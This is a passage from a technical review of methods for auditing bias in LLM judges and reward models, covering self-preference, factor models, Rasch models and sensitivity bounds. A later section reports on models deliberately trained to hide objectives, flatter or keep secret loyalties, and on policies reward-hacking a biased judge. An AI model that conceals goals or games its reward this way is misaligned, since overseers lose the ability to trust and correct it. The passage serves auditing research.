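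GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while two older Claude models hardly did. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, especially for faithfulness to the source text. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their own family, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. These effects were around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the size of the gap in score between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

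Noise in the human scores could create an effect of that size. The raters' agreement (Krippendorff's α) averaged 0.28, where 1 is perfect. If that is roughly the reliability of one rater, the average of three has a reliability of 0.54. Suppose an unbiased judge with a β of 0.8 writes answers that are really 0.05 better than the rest. By the same reasoning as for matched scores, the regression would give a self-preference of 0.8 × 0.46 × 0.05 = 0.018. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences in quality can inflate their estimates. They got similar results when they replaced the human scores with scores from judges in a family they had excluded from the comparison.

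The regression and the column contrast also give different results when all judges share a preference. Suppose every judge scores GPT answers 0.03 higher than people do. The column contrast is zero, because GPT judges score these answers no higher than other judges do. The regression estimates that GPT judges have a bias of about 0.03 towards their own family, because it compares them only with people.

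### A bias that every judge shares

A crossed panel needs no gold labels, and the auditor doesn't have to name the feature that judges favour. But if all the judges favour it equally, the extra support is counted in b_c and looks like quality. In Żatuchin's product data, models chose their own descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time, and chose other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5% of the time. This 1.3-point difference doesn't reflect the much larger gap between the models' choices and people's.

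Finding a gap between models' preferences and people's requires human judges, and a model's preference for model-written text isn't always a bias. In a study by Laurito and colleagues, human research assistants chose GPT-4's abstracts of scientific papers over human-written ones 60% of the time. The models tested chose GPT-4's abstracts 52% to 82% of the time, so much of their preference may be justified.

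Judges from different developers often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found even stronger dependence among accurate frontier judges than in their main panel, including between judges from different providers. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared errors. Factor models are meant to infer such errors from the scores, but they need assumptions of their own.

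Averaging can also make a panel worse than its best member. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compared judges' rankings of AI tools with those of medical specialists. The average correlation with the specialists' rankings was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, −0.200 for GPT-5.5, and −0.067 for a panel of models.

### Different standards

The column contrast also counts a legitimate difference in standards as bias. Suppose one developer trains its models to be cautious. A judge from that family may reward caution in every family's answers, but its own family's answers will benefit most. Whether that is a bias depends on how much caution the task requires, and the panel's verdicts can't show that.

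*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* found that four judges of scientific answers all rewarded varied citations more than people did, but differed in how they treated the number of citations. A one-standard-deviation advantage in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points with the judges, but by 1.8 with people. The same advantage in the number of citations lowered its chance by 12.8 points with Skywork and 2.1 with Llama, and had no clear effect with the other two. A crossed panel would not reveal the shared preference for variety. If models related to Skywork happened to cite few sources, Skywork's penalty for many citations would look like family preference.

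Giving all the judges the same written criteria, which should reduce such differences, had little effect in either crossed study. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions too high with a rubric and 1.26 without one. Awuni and colleagues found a lift of 0.067 with a rubric and 0.063 with a neutral prompt. Judges may interpret the same criteria differently. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges could be fairly consistent with themselves yet disagree substantially with one another about what counts as safe.

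Expert labels can show whether the extra support is deserved. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), physicians labelled five models' answers to 3,800 questions as correct or incorrect. Four of the five models rated their own answers more favourably than judges from other families did. An auditor with such labels can check the answers that a model accepts from its own family but outside judges reject. If physicians marked most of them correct, the model probably has relevant knowledge that the outside judges lack. If physicians marked most of them incorrect, the model's standard is too lenient for this task, whether or not familiarity is the reason.

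## Inferring quality as a hidden factor behind many judges' scores

A crossed panel cannot separate quality from a preference that all its judges share. *CARE* describes a method meant to remove shared preferences too. It treats the judges' scores as the result of hidden factors and tries to recover all of them from the scores. One factor is quality, and the others are confounders, such as length or style, that sway many judges at once.

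### Why averaging fails

Averaging removes errors only if they are independent. Suppose each judge's error has variance 1 and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ. The error in the average of p judges then has variance

ρ + (1 − ρ)/p.

With ρ = 0, ten judges reduce the variance to 0.1. With ρ = 0.5, they reduce it only to 0.55, and no number of judges can bring it below 0.5.

Giving accurate judges more weight doesn't correct for mistakes that judges share. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example in which a method that assumes judges err independently assigns a probability near 1 to the wrong label, even though it uses each judge's exact accuracy. The method counts one mistake repeated by several judges as several pieces of evidence.

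High agreement is therefore hard to interpret. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three LLM judges and three human examiners graded the same 15 answers from a Thai bar exam. Krippendorff's α was 0.77 among the LLMs and 0.36 among the humans. The LLMs may have agreed more because they graded more carefully or because they had the same habits.

### Separating direct links from hidden factors

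*CARE* starts from the precision matrix Θ, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores. If two judges' scores are unrelated once all the other scores are known, their entry in Θ is zero (for normally distributed scores). Hidden factors make most entries non-zero, because they connect every pair of judges that responds to them. The method splits the matrix into two parts:

Θ = S − L.

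S contains direct links between judges, such as those from quirks shared by two versions of one model. The method assumes S is sparse, meaning most of its entries are zero. L contains the links that come from hidden factors, and its rank is at most the number of factors.

For example, suppose three judges' scores each equal a hidden factor plus independent noise, both with variance 1. Each score has variance 2, and each pair has covariance 1. The inverse of this covariance matrix has 0.75 on the diagonal and −0.25 elsewhere. S is the identity matrix because there are no direct links, and every entry of L is 0.25. L has rank one, which matches the single hidden factor.

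With real scores, the method looks for the S and L that minimise

½‖Θ̂ − (S − L)‖² + γ(‖S‖₁ + τ‖L‖∗).

The first term measures how poorly S − L fits the estimated precision matrix. ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of S's entries, and penalising it sets weak links to zero. ‖L‖∗ is the sum of L's singular values, and penalising it keeps the number of factors small. The constants γ and τ control the two penalties.

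### From factors to a quality score

A version for numerical scores, CARE-SVD, breaks L into separate factors:

L = λ₁u₁u₁ᵀ + λ₂u₂u₂ᵀ + …

Each vector u lists the judges' loadings on one factor, which measure how strongly each judge responds to it, and λ is the factor's overall strength. CARE-SVD treats the strongest factor as quality and uses its loadings to weight the judges' scores.

The scores don't determine the factors without further assumptions, because rotating the factors can leave L unchanged. *CARE* proves that L identifies the factors if they are independent of one another, differ in strength, and have orthogonal loadings. Two factors' loadings are orthogonal if multiplying each judge's two loadings and adding up the products gives zero. Even then, L determines the factors only up to sign and order, so we can't tell from L which one is quality.

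Orthogonality is a strong condition. Suppose three equally noisy judges respond equally to quality, with loadings of (1, 1, 1). A confounder with loadings of (0.5, 0, −0.5) meets the condition, but one with (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) does not. The confounder has to raise some judges' scores and lower others', so a preference that all the judges share violates the condition. It is also doubtful that familiarity is independent of quality, since predictable text tends to be better up to a point.

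Small violations cause small errors, unless two factors are almost equally strong. The researchers also suggest subtracting the other factors' weights from the quality weights. In simulations, this improved the estimates when loadings overlapped and made them slightly worse when they didn't.

### Using three groups of judges

CARE-Tensor, a version for binary labels and preferences, avoids the orthogonality condition. It assumes that quality and a single confounder are each either high or low, so there are four kinds of answer. It uses S to divide the judges into three groups with no strong direct links between groups. If X₁, X₂ and X₃ are the groups' scores for an answer, then

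E[X₁ ⊗ X₂ ⊗ X₃] = Σ π_qc · μ⁽¹⁾_qc ⊗ μ⁽²⁾_qc ⊗ μ⁽³⁾_qc.

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every combination of one score from each group. The sum runs over the four kinds of answer, π_qc is the share of answers with quality q and confounder c, and μ⁽ᵏ⁾_qc holds group k's average scores for them. Products of three groups' scores normally have only one such decomposition, whereas products of two would leave the rotation problem unsolved. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a particular answer is good.

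The three groups' scores must be independent once an answer's quality and confounder are known, and the method must have divided the judges correctly. In a simulation with 12 judges, using S to form the groups reduced the error more than tenfold compared with forming them at random. All four kinds of answer must also occur, and their average scores must differ in enough ways to tell them apart. This last condition fails if every judge responds to quality and the confounder in the same ratio, because the four sets of averages then lie on a line.

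CARE-Tensor must still identify which two of the four kinds of answer are good. Without labels, it picks the two that score highest on the leading factor of L. Suppose quality adds 0.5 to a typical judge's score and familiarity adds 0.9. The four averages are then 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4, and the top two both belong to familiar answers, so CARE-Tensor would report familiarity as quality.

### Results on 12 benchmarks

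The researchers used panels of up to 20 open-weight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On six benchmarks with numerical scores, CARE-SVD had a lower mean absolute error than all four earlier methods they tested.

| Benchmark | Source of the reference scores | Majority vote | Plain average | CARE-SVD | Change from best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET (simplified sentences) | Human ratings | 31.2 | 33.7 | 27.6 | −5% |
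| FeedbackQA (answers to questions) | Human ratings | 0.822 | 0.830 | 0.730 | −8% |
| Review-5K (research papers) | Conference reviewers | 2.61 | 2.27 | 1.96 | −14% |
| Summarize from Feedback | Human ratings | 1.42 | 1.39 | 1.33 | −3% |
| UltraFeedback (chat answers) | GPT-4 and human ratings | 0.851 | 0.686 | 0.623 | −8% |
| Yelp (customer reviews) | The customers' own stars | 0.923 | 1.037 | 0.694 | −25% |

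*CARE* reports error reductions of up to 26.8%. The largest reduction is for CARE-SVD relative to majority vote on UltraFeedback, where plain averaging also did much better than majority vote. CARE-SVD's error there is 9% lower than that of averaging.

The other six benchmarks use binary labels or preferences, and either CARE-SVD or CARE-Tensor had the highest accuracy on five of them. The better version varied by benchmark, so an auditor without labels would not know which to use. On SHP, a set of human preferences, CARE-Tensor was right 69.5% of the time, plain averaging 63.4% and CARE-SVD only 54.3%. CARE-SVD also did worse than averaging on two sets of safety-related preferences, but it beat CARE-Tensor on Chatbot Arena votes and on toxic comments.

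The researchers set aside a labeled 15% of the data and chose the penalties that worked best on it, so the results don't show how well the method works without labels. The reference scores may also reflect the same preferences as the judges' scores, especially on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 helped produce them.

### Which factor is quality

*CARE* justifies choosing the strongest factor by arguing that quality usually causes the most variation shared across judges, while confounders are weaker or affect only a few judges. The researchers checked this against the reference scores. On four of the six numerical benchmarks they recovered several factors, and the strongest one gave the lowest error each time. On Review-5K, for example, its error was 1.95 and the next best factor's was 2.22. On the other two they found only one usable factor, so they had nothing to compare it with.

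Finding a single factor doesn't mean that the judges are unbiased. Suppose every judge's score is

0.5Q + 0.9C + noise,

where Q is quality, C is familiarity, and the two are independent with variance 1. The judges share only one factor, 0.5Q + 0.9C. Its variance is 0.25 + 0.81 = 1.06, of which familiarity contributes 76%. The factor has a correlation of 0.87 with familiarity and 0.49 with quality. If Q and C are normally distributed, swapping the weights to 0.9Q + 0.5C gives scores with exactly the same distribution. Reweighting the judges can't help, because every weighted sum contains Q and C in the same ratio.

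Small differences in how judges weight familiarity hardly help. If half the judges gave it a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.9, there would be two factors, but the stronger one would have a correlation of only 0.53 with quality, the same as a plain average of the scores.

A simulation in *CARE* shows a similar failure. In each group of 12 simulated judges, eight responded only to the confounder, three only to quality and one to both. As the confounder grew stronger, CARE-SVD's accuracy fell towards chance. CARE-Tensor remained accurate, but the researchers gave it the correct groups and used labelled examples to identify which answers were good.

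When the strongest factor may not be quality, *CARE* suggests looking for one on which all competent judges have similar loadings. This can rule out a confounder that affects only a few judges. In a test on FeedbackQA, the researchers added two human raters and two simple programs, one sensitive to length and the other to particular words. One factor had a loading of 0.74 for one of the programs and 0.60 for a small Gemma model, but less than 0.1 for both humans, so it was clearly not quality. In the example above, though, familiarity affects every judge equally, so it would pass this test.

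There is also some reason to doubt that the factor identified as quality in the FeedbackQA test is really quality. Its loading was 0.80 for Mistral-7B but only 0.34 for each human. Noisy human ratings could explain the gap, but so could a preference that the models share and people don't.

Another suggestion is to choose the factor that best matches a set of anchor labels. In the example, an auditor with 50 accurate labels would estimate the factor's correlation with quality at about 0.49, give or take 0.11. The auditor would discover the problem but would have no better factor to choose. As with the anchor gate, labels from a model with the same preference could hide the problem altogether.

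Shin and Sala (2026), two of the researchers behind CARE, later addressed this limitation in *VoirDire*. They prove that if two factors are equally strong and normally distributed, even unlimited scores can't show which one is quality. They therefore have judges score paired rewrites that differ in features such as formatting or wordiness, then reduce the influence on the final score of the combinations of judges' scores that change most. This gave the best result on 11 of 12 benchmarks and lowered the error on Yelp from CARE-SVD's 0.694 to 0.508. Labelled data again helped to choose the settings, and also the kinds of rewrite.

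The rewrites must leave quality unchanged, as in other paired designs. They also can't correct the scores of a panel in which every judge gives 0.5Q + 0.9C. Making an answer more familiar would raise all the scores together, which would reveal the judges' preference for familiarity. But quality also moves all the scores together, so removing that shared movement would remove the effect of quality too. The auditor would need an evaluator that weighs quality and familiarity differently, such as a person.

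### Many-facet Rasch models

Psychometricians have long had to separate the quality of an essay from the strictness of the person marking it. A common tool is the many-facet Rasch model. The log-odds that judge j gives essay n a score of k, rather than k − 1, on criterion i are

log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ_n − α_j − δ_i − τ_k.

Here θ_n is the essay's quality, α_j the judge's severity, δ_i the difficulty of the criterion and τ_k the difficulty of reaching score k. If θ is 1 and δ and τ are 0, a judge with severity 0.5 prefers the higher score 62% of the time, and a judge with severity −0.5 does so 82% of the time.

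The basic model assumes that all judges are equally consistent, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls potentially unrealistic. It also assumes that a better essay has a higher chance of passing with any judge, as *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) points out. The model therefore can't test whether the judges are rewarding quality.

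Only differences between the terms matter, as in the Bradley–Terry model, so an analyst has to choose a zero point. They can either make the judges' severities add up to zero or set the severity of human scores to zero.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows how much this choice can hide. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting the data. Twelve LLM judges each scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school examination, three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points higher than the human reference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. Despite this 219-point gap, all twelve judges' scores correlated similarly with the human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56.

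Eleven of the twelve judges were harsher than the human reference, and the panel averaged 88 points below it. If the severities had to add up to zero, Llama would appear 118 points too lenient and Sonnet 101 points too harsh. The gap between them would still be 219 points, but the estimates would no longer show the 88 points of shared harshness.

The ENEM reference scores come from online marking services, which may themselves be lenient. A second set of essays, in English, provides stronger evidence because two trained people marked each one. Their average scores differed by at most 1% of the scale. Eleven LLM judges scored the essays lower than the two people did, by an average of 19% of the scale, and every judge was harsher than the people on all four essay sets.

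Sunkavalli corrected each judge using the average gap between its scores and human scores on ten ENEM essays, which reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 167. Using 100 essays reduced it only to 160, because judges also disagreed with people about individual essays. Having a judge score the same essay repeatedly made its average score more stable but didn't correct its severity.

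Uniform harshness doesn't change which essay ranks first. A shared preference for familiar text can, because it raises some scores more than others.

### Measurement invariance and differential functioning

Measurement invariance means that an instrument works the same way whoever uses it and whatever they apply it to. For an LLM judge, this means that two equally good answers should have the same chance of a high score, whoever wrote them. A test question violates invariance through differential item functioning when it favours one group over another of equal ability. For example, a mathematics problem about cricket may be harder for pupils who don't know the rules.

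The equivalent for judges is differential rater functioning. The analyst adds a term β_jm for judge j's treatment of group m:

log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ_n − α_j − δ_i − τ_k − β_jm.

If the groups are the model families that wrote the answers, a negative β for a family means that the judge is unusually lenient towards it. The β parameter plays much the same role as the interaction in a crossed family panel.

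In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) applied this to nine language models that rated social media comments for hatefulness. They took each comment's underlying score from earlier human ratings and tested whether the models treated comments about 14 groups of people differently. Of the 126 combinations of model and group, 82 showed a significant difference. All nine models were more likely to flag comments about Muslims than their general severity would predict.

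Sachdeva and Boudol could see this shared tendency because human raters had set the scale. When they built a scale from the models' ratings alone, its comment scores had a rank correlation of 0.916 with the human ones. Despite this close agreement, a scale built only from the models' ratings would include any tendency common to all nine models in the comments' scores.

Splitting each judge's preference into a shared part and an individual part shows why. Suppose judge j's score for answer n is Q_n + c_j F_n, where F_n is familiarity, c_j is the judge's preference for it, and c̄ is the panel's average preference. Then

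Q_n + c_j F_n = (Q_n + c̄F_n) + (c_j − c̄)F_n.

The first bracket is the same for every judge, so the model treats it as the answer's quality. Only the second part, which differs between judges, can show up as differential functioning. If three judges have preferences of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, the analyst sees differences of −0.3, 0 and 0.3 and mistakes Q + 0.9F for quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* uses the same substitution to prove non-identification for one judge. CARE-SVD's orthogonality condition avoids the ambiguity only by assuming that c̄ is zero, at least when the judges respond equally to quality.

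Checks on a panel's consistency don't reveal the shared part either. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) first tests whether a judge's scores stay stable when its instructions contain typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. A judge that always favours familiar answers could pass, because it would favour them under every version of the instructions. The second test therefore compares the judge with people.

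In another study, comparing LLM judges' ratings with people's revealed a large gap that internal checks had missed. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted separate many-facet Rasch models to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by 17 LLM judges and eight people. The LLM panel looked more reliable, at 0.948 against 0.859 for the people. If both panels had measured the same quality, their estimates should have had a correlation of about √(0.948 × 0.859) = 0.90, but the actual correlation was 0.37.

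Some of the human raters were crowd workers, who may have had their own shared habits. When Cong and colleagues compared only the seven larger LLM judges with the three human experts, the rank correlation rose to 0.69.

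## Testing an audit and bounding its error when the source of bias is unknown

Comparing a panel of judges with people can show that the judges share a preference without showing what they prefer. An auditor given a reward model but no list of suspected biases has a similar problem, because most tests start from such a list. For example, *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested LLM judges for 12 named biases. One test added an invented book citation to an answer and checked whether the verdict changed.

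### Searching for biases automatically

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) give a language model sampled answers with their rewards and have it list attributes that might explain the high rewards. Other models then rewrite answers to add or remove each attribute, changing as little else as possible. An attribute counts as a bias if it raises the average reward but a trusted judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually prefers the version without it. The search then tries variations of the most promising attributes.

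A search for biases in Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model, covered 20 topics. Seventeen candidates survived filtering, and ten of them held up on new data. On questions about political opinions, the reward model favoured answers with three spaces between words. The search found this by luck. One sampled answer contained a typo, so the language model proposed spelling errors, then repeated words, then extra spaces, although the first two lowered the reward. On questions about made-up events, adding specific false details raised the reward by 2.5 on average, while Sonnet preferred the version with those details only 16% of the time.

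The search reports only preferences on which the reward model and Sonnet disagree, so it will usually drop familiarity from its list if both favour familiar wording. *BiasScope* (2026) searches automatically for unlisted biases in LLM judges, and *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six possible biases in another reward model from 50 pairs of answers.

### Blind tests with planted biases

Researchers can test what an audit misses by planting a bias and checking whether the audit finds it. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy raised the audited score of answers that began with a word like "Sure", or that contained headings or lists. They lowered the trusted judge's score by the same amount and added random noise to both scores. The first step of their search could propose the right attribute even when the noise was large compared with the bonus. It did best when the attribute was common among the sampled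 answers but far from universal. Each condition had only ten trials, and all three attributes are easy to notice and name. Because the trusted judge's score always penalizes the attribute, the setup can't test whether the audit would find a bias that both scores share.

In a blind test, the auditors don't know what the organisers planted. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered the objective. Even if the teams were a random sample of auditors, that result would be compatible with a true success rate from 19% to 99%. All four teams also examined the same model. Auditors can question a language model in conversation, whereas a reward model only returns numbers.

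Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test of 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in four ways. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model, and 58.0% with the best tool, which had the model continue many pieces of raw text.

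The agent's success depended just as much on how the organisers planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which group is more like a model with a natural bias.

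Planted biases may be easier to find than natural ones, because brief training on one subject leaves clear traces. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for these traces in a model's token probabilities. Researchers had planted 52 false beliefs about reward models in a language model and then trained it to hide them, and the method recovered several. A bias that developed gradually throughout training might not leave such clear traces.

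How easily an audit finds a bias also depends on what the bias is about. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about race, gender and age in models, and an auditing agent found the racial biases most easily and the age biases least easily. Access to the model's internals improved the audits for race but worsened them for age. On one age-biased model, audits without this access scored at least 3 out of 5, while every audit that altered the model's activations scored 1.

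The organisers should also confirm that the planted bias took hold. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models. Only seven showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts and clearly more often than the original model, so an audit that finds nothing in the other six may be correct.

### False alarms and biases that training exploits

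AuditBench counts one correct guess in ten as a success and doesn't penalise the nine wrong ones, but a real audit has to. In about a quarter of the audit sessions in *Distill to Detect* (2026), the auditor reported a bias towards nuclear energy that nobody had planted. Someone who ran ten such sessions and accepted a finding from any one of them would report this bias with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. Requiring several sessions to agree would help, but auditors could still repeatedly report a harmless quirk of the original model. The organisers should therefore include unmodified models and compare how often auditors report each bias in the modified and unmodified models.

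Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in an LLM judge by adding 0.5 to its score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praising itself. They then trained a small model to maximise the score. The detectors were given the answers and total scores but no information about the bonus. An agent that compared early answers with late ones detected the exploitation in all six runs where it occurred. Two monitors that examined one training step at a time each missed three. These six runs can't measure false alarms because they all contained exploitation.

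An auditor could use the same approach on a reward model with an unknown bias, by training a model against it and watching how the answers change. But the small model never exploited the planted bias in two of the eight settings, so finding no suspicious change doesn't show that the reward model is unbiased. Exploitation also started later when the feature favored by the bias rarely appeared in good answers. On one dataset, it began at step 116 for a bias towards certain words and at step 478 for a bias towards self-praise.

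A fixed set of answers can't replace this training either. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that a reward model can get identical results on such a set whether correcting its bias would help or do harm. The effect of the correction depends on the model that the developer trains with the reward model.

### Planting a difference in quality

Planting a known bias tests whether an audit can detect a preference, but not whether it can tell that preference apart from a response to quality. Suppose the organisers add 0.3F to every reward, where F is familiarity. The slope of a regression of reward on familiarity will rise by exactly 0.3, however strongly familiarity correlates with quality. If the original reward model was unbiased but familiar answers were better, the slope might go from 0.4 to 0.7. The regression passes the test, but anyone who read its slope as bias would wrongly conclude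 that the original model had a bias of 0.4.

To catch this mistake, the organisers have to plant a difference in quality without a bias. RATE's typo test did this by adding typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. For familiarity, they could insert factual errors only into the less familiar answers, then score all the answers with a program that subtracts a point for each inserted error. The program has no preference for familiar text, so any preference the audit finds is false.

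### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which the suspected cause can't have an effect but the suspected sources of error can. If the audit finds an effect there, something is wrong with its design.

Suppose an auditor matches answers from a reward model's own family with answers of supposedly equal quality from other families, and finds that the reward model gives higher rewards to the related ones. For programming questions, the auditor can repeat the analysis using test results instead of rewards, since familiarity can't affect whether code passes a test. If 64% of the related answers pass and only 60% of their matches do, the matched answers still differ in quality, and some of the difference in reward may be deserved.

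A result near zero is reassuring only if its margin of error is small. With 400 pairs, pass rates near 60% and independent results within each pair, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 4,800 pairs. Even a precise result for code wouldn't show that the matching works for essays.

Roytburg and colleagues' substitute answers play a similar role, because a judge that picks another model's inferior answer can't be voting for its own work. Randomly shuffling the authorship labels is a weaker control. It breaks the link between authorship and quality as well as the one between authorship and familiarity, so a badly confounded design would pass.

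### How large a quality gap would explain the preference

A sensitivity analysis asks how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to produce the whole result. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, provide a formula for linear regressions. If D is the suspected cause and Y the outcome, the largest error that an omitted variable can cause is

√( R²_Y · R²_D / (1 − R²_D) ) · sd_Y / sd_D.

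R²_D is the share of the variation in D that the omitted variable explains after adjusting for the measured controls. R²_Y is the share of the variation in Y that it explains after adjusting for the controls and D. The two standard deviations are those of D and Y after these same adjustments.

Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 answers from 0 to 100, and models from its own family wrote half of them. After adjustment for length and topic, the related answers score 7 points higher. The remaining standard deviation is 20 for scores and 0.5 for authorship, so the last factor, their ratio, is 40. For an omitted variable to explain all 7 points, the square root must equal 7/40, or 0.175. If the variable explains equal shares of the remaining variance in authorship and score, each share must be about 16%. Cinelli and Hazlett call this figure the robustness value.

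When the omitted variable is quality, the same condition simplifies to a product: the gap in average quality between the two groups, multiplied by the points the reward model gives per unit of quality, must equal 7. The table measures quality in standard deviations within each group, and its last column assumes that quality is normally distributed.

| Share of remaining score variation due to quality | Points per standard deviation of quality | Gap needed to explain 7 points | How often a random related answer would beat a random unrelated one |
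|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 8 | 0.87 | 73% |
| 64% | 16 | 0.44 | 62% |
| 100% | 20 | 0.35 | 60% |

The first row corresponds to the robustness value and makes the preference look fairly secure. But a good reward model should respond strongly to quality, so the lower rows are more realistic, and there a modest advantage is enough to explain the whole preference. The last row is the extreme scenario that *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) recommends reporting alongside the robustness value. In that row, quality would need to explain only 3% of the variation in authorship.

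*Challenges in Statistics* (2025) describes how analysts often judge whether such a confounder is plausible by comparing it with the variables they have measured. An auditor might show that a confounder as strong as length couldn't explain the preference, but a difference in quality still could, because quality should influence a reward model much more than length does. If the related answers are instead worse, the real bias is larger than 7 points.

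Paul Rosenbaum's bounds for matched pairs use an odds ratio, Γ. A Γ of 2 means that hidden differences could make the odds of being the related answer up to twice as high for one member of a pair as for the other. If authorship itself has no effect, related answers can win at most Γ/(1 + Γ) of the pairs. If they win 57%, a Γ of 0.57/0.43, or 1.33, would explain the preference. With 1,000 pairs, a Γ of about 1.19 would be enough to make the preference statistically insignificant. *Sensitivity Analysis for Quantiles of Hidden Biases in Matched Observational Studies* (2023) warns that this method can be too pessimistic when a few pairs have exceptionally large hidden differences.

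These calculations apply to a single evaluator. In a crossed panel, a simple quality gap cancels out, so an omitted variable could explain a seven-point lift only if it affected related judges differently from the others.

### Reporting a range

An auditor who can't justify a single value for the quality gap can report every bias compatible with the plausible gaps. Statisticians call this partial identification. If the reward model gives 16 points per standard deviation of quality, then

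bias = 7 − 16 × (quality gap).

If the gap is between −0.1 and 0.3, the bias is between 2.2 and 8.6 points, so the reward model favours its own family. If the gap could be as large as 0.5, the bias could be as low as −1 point, so even its direction is uncertain.

Sampling error widens the range further. With 1,000 answers, it adds about 2.5 points at each end, enough for the first range to include zero. With 100,000 answers, it adds only 0.25 points, but the range from 2.2 to 8.6 remains because it comes from uncertainty about quality, not from having too few scores.

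Without any assumption about quality, the range of possible effects is too wide to be useful. Each answer has only one author, so half the scores needed for the comparison are missing. If the related answers average 57 and the others 50, filling in the missing scores with 0 or 100 gives effects from −46.5 to 53.5.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) notes that data alone can't even refute the assumption that omitted variables cause no bias. Anchor labels can narrow the range. With 100 accurate labels, half of them for related answers, the auditor could estimate the quality gap to within about 0.4 standard deviations, or 6 points of score. With 1,000 labels, the margin would be about 2 points.

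Sensitivity analysis and partial identification both need a named comparison, such as related versus unrelated answers, so neither can bound the effect of an attribute nobody has proposed.

### Looking for bias inside the judge

Xu, Li and colleagues (*Inside the Unfair Judge*, 2026) looked for bias in a judge's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it reads a text. They took 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks, each with an answer from one of six language models. For each of seven bias types, they made a favourable and an unfavourable version of every answer. Four types only add a note, such as "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful", and the other three edit the wording or insert citations. Six graduate students checked 500 reworded answers and found no significant loss of quality.

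The unfavourable versions lowered the average score from all seven judges tested, while the favourable ones had little effect on average. Llama-3.1-8B gave the original answers an average of 5.84 out of 10. This fell to 4.28 with a note that most reviewers disliked the answer, and to 5.38 even with a note that most reviewers liked it. It rose to 6.61 with a claim that the answer had been carefully revised. Some of these reactions may be reasonable, since genuine reviewers' opinions would be evidence of quality.

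To find where the bias appears, Xu and colleagues recorded the activations of three open-weight judges at the last token of the input. For each answer whose score had moved by at least two points in the expected direction, they subtracted the original version's activations from the altered version's. The typical difference gives a direction v for that type of bias. They also trained classifiers to separate original from altered versions, and these gave similar but not identical directions.

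They then tested whether moving the activations along this direction changes the score. If h is the list of activations in one layer, they replaced it with

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength of the change. Adding v while the judge read an original answer changed its score much as the unfavourable cue had. Subtracting v while it read an altered answer brought the score back close to the original. As a negative control, they used random directions of the same length, which moved scores at most about a tenth as much.

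The directions also helped predict which unfavourable versions would lose at least one point. On three benchmarks that Xu and colleagues had not used to find the directions, the predictor correctly identified the lowered score in a pair of one lowered and one fair score 82% of the time. A language model given only the text was correct 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

This doesn't show that the directions would reveal an unknown bias, because the three benchmarks had new questions but the same seven types of bias. But steering a judge with the direction for the wrong type moved scores 2 to 2.5 times less than the right direction did, and 2.8 to 4.5 times more than a random one. The directions therefore overlap, and a probe built from seven biases might detect an eighth that resembles them. An auditor could test this by building the probe from six types and trying it on the seventh.

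The overlap might not represent bias. The researchers selected answers whose scores had dropped sharply, so the directions may partly represent the judge's prediction that an answer is bad. If so, a factual error could push the activations the same way. An auditor should insert factual errors into some answers and check whether the probe flags those too.

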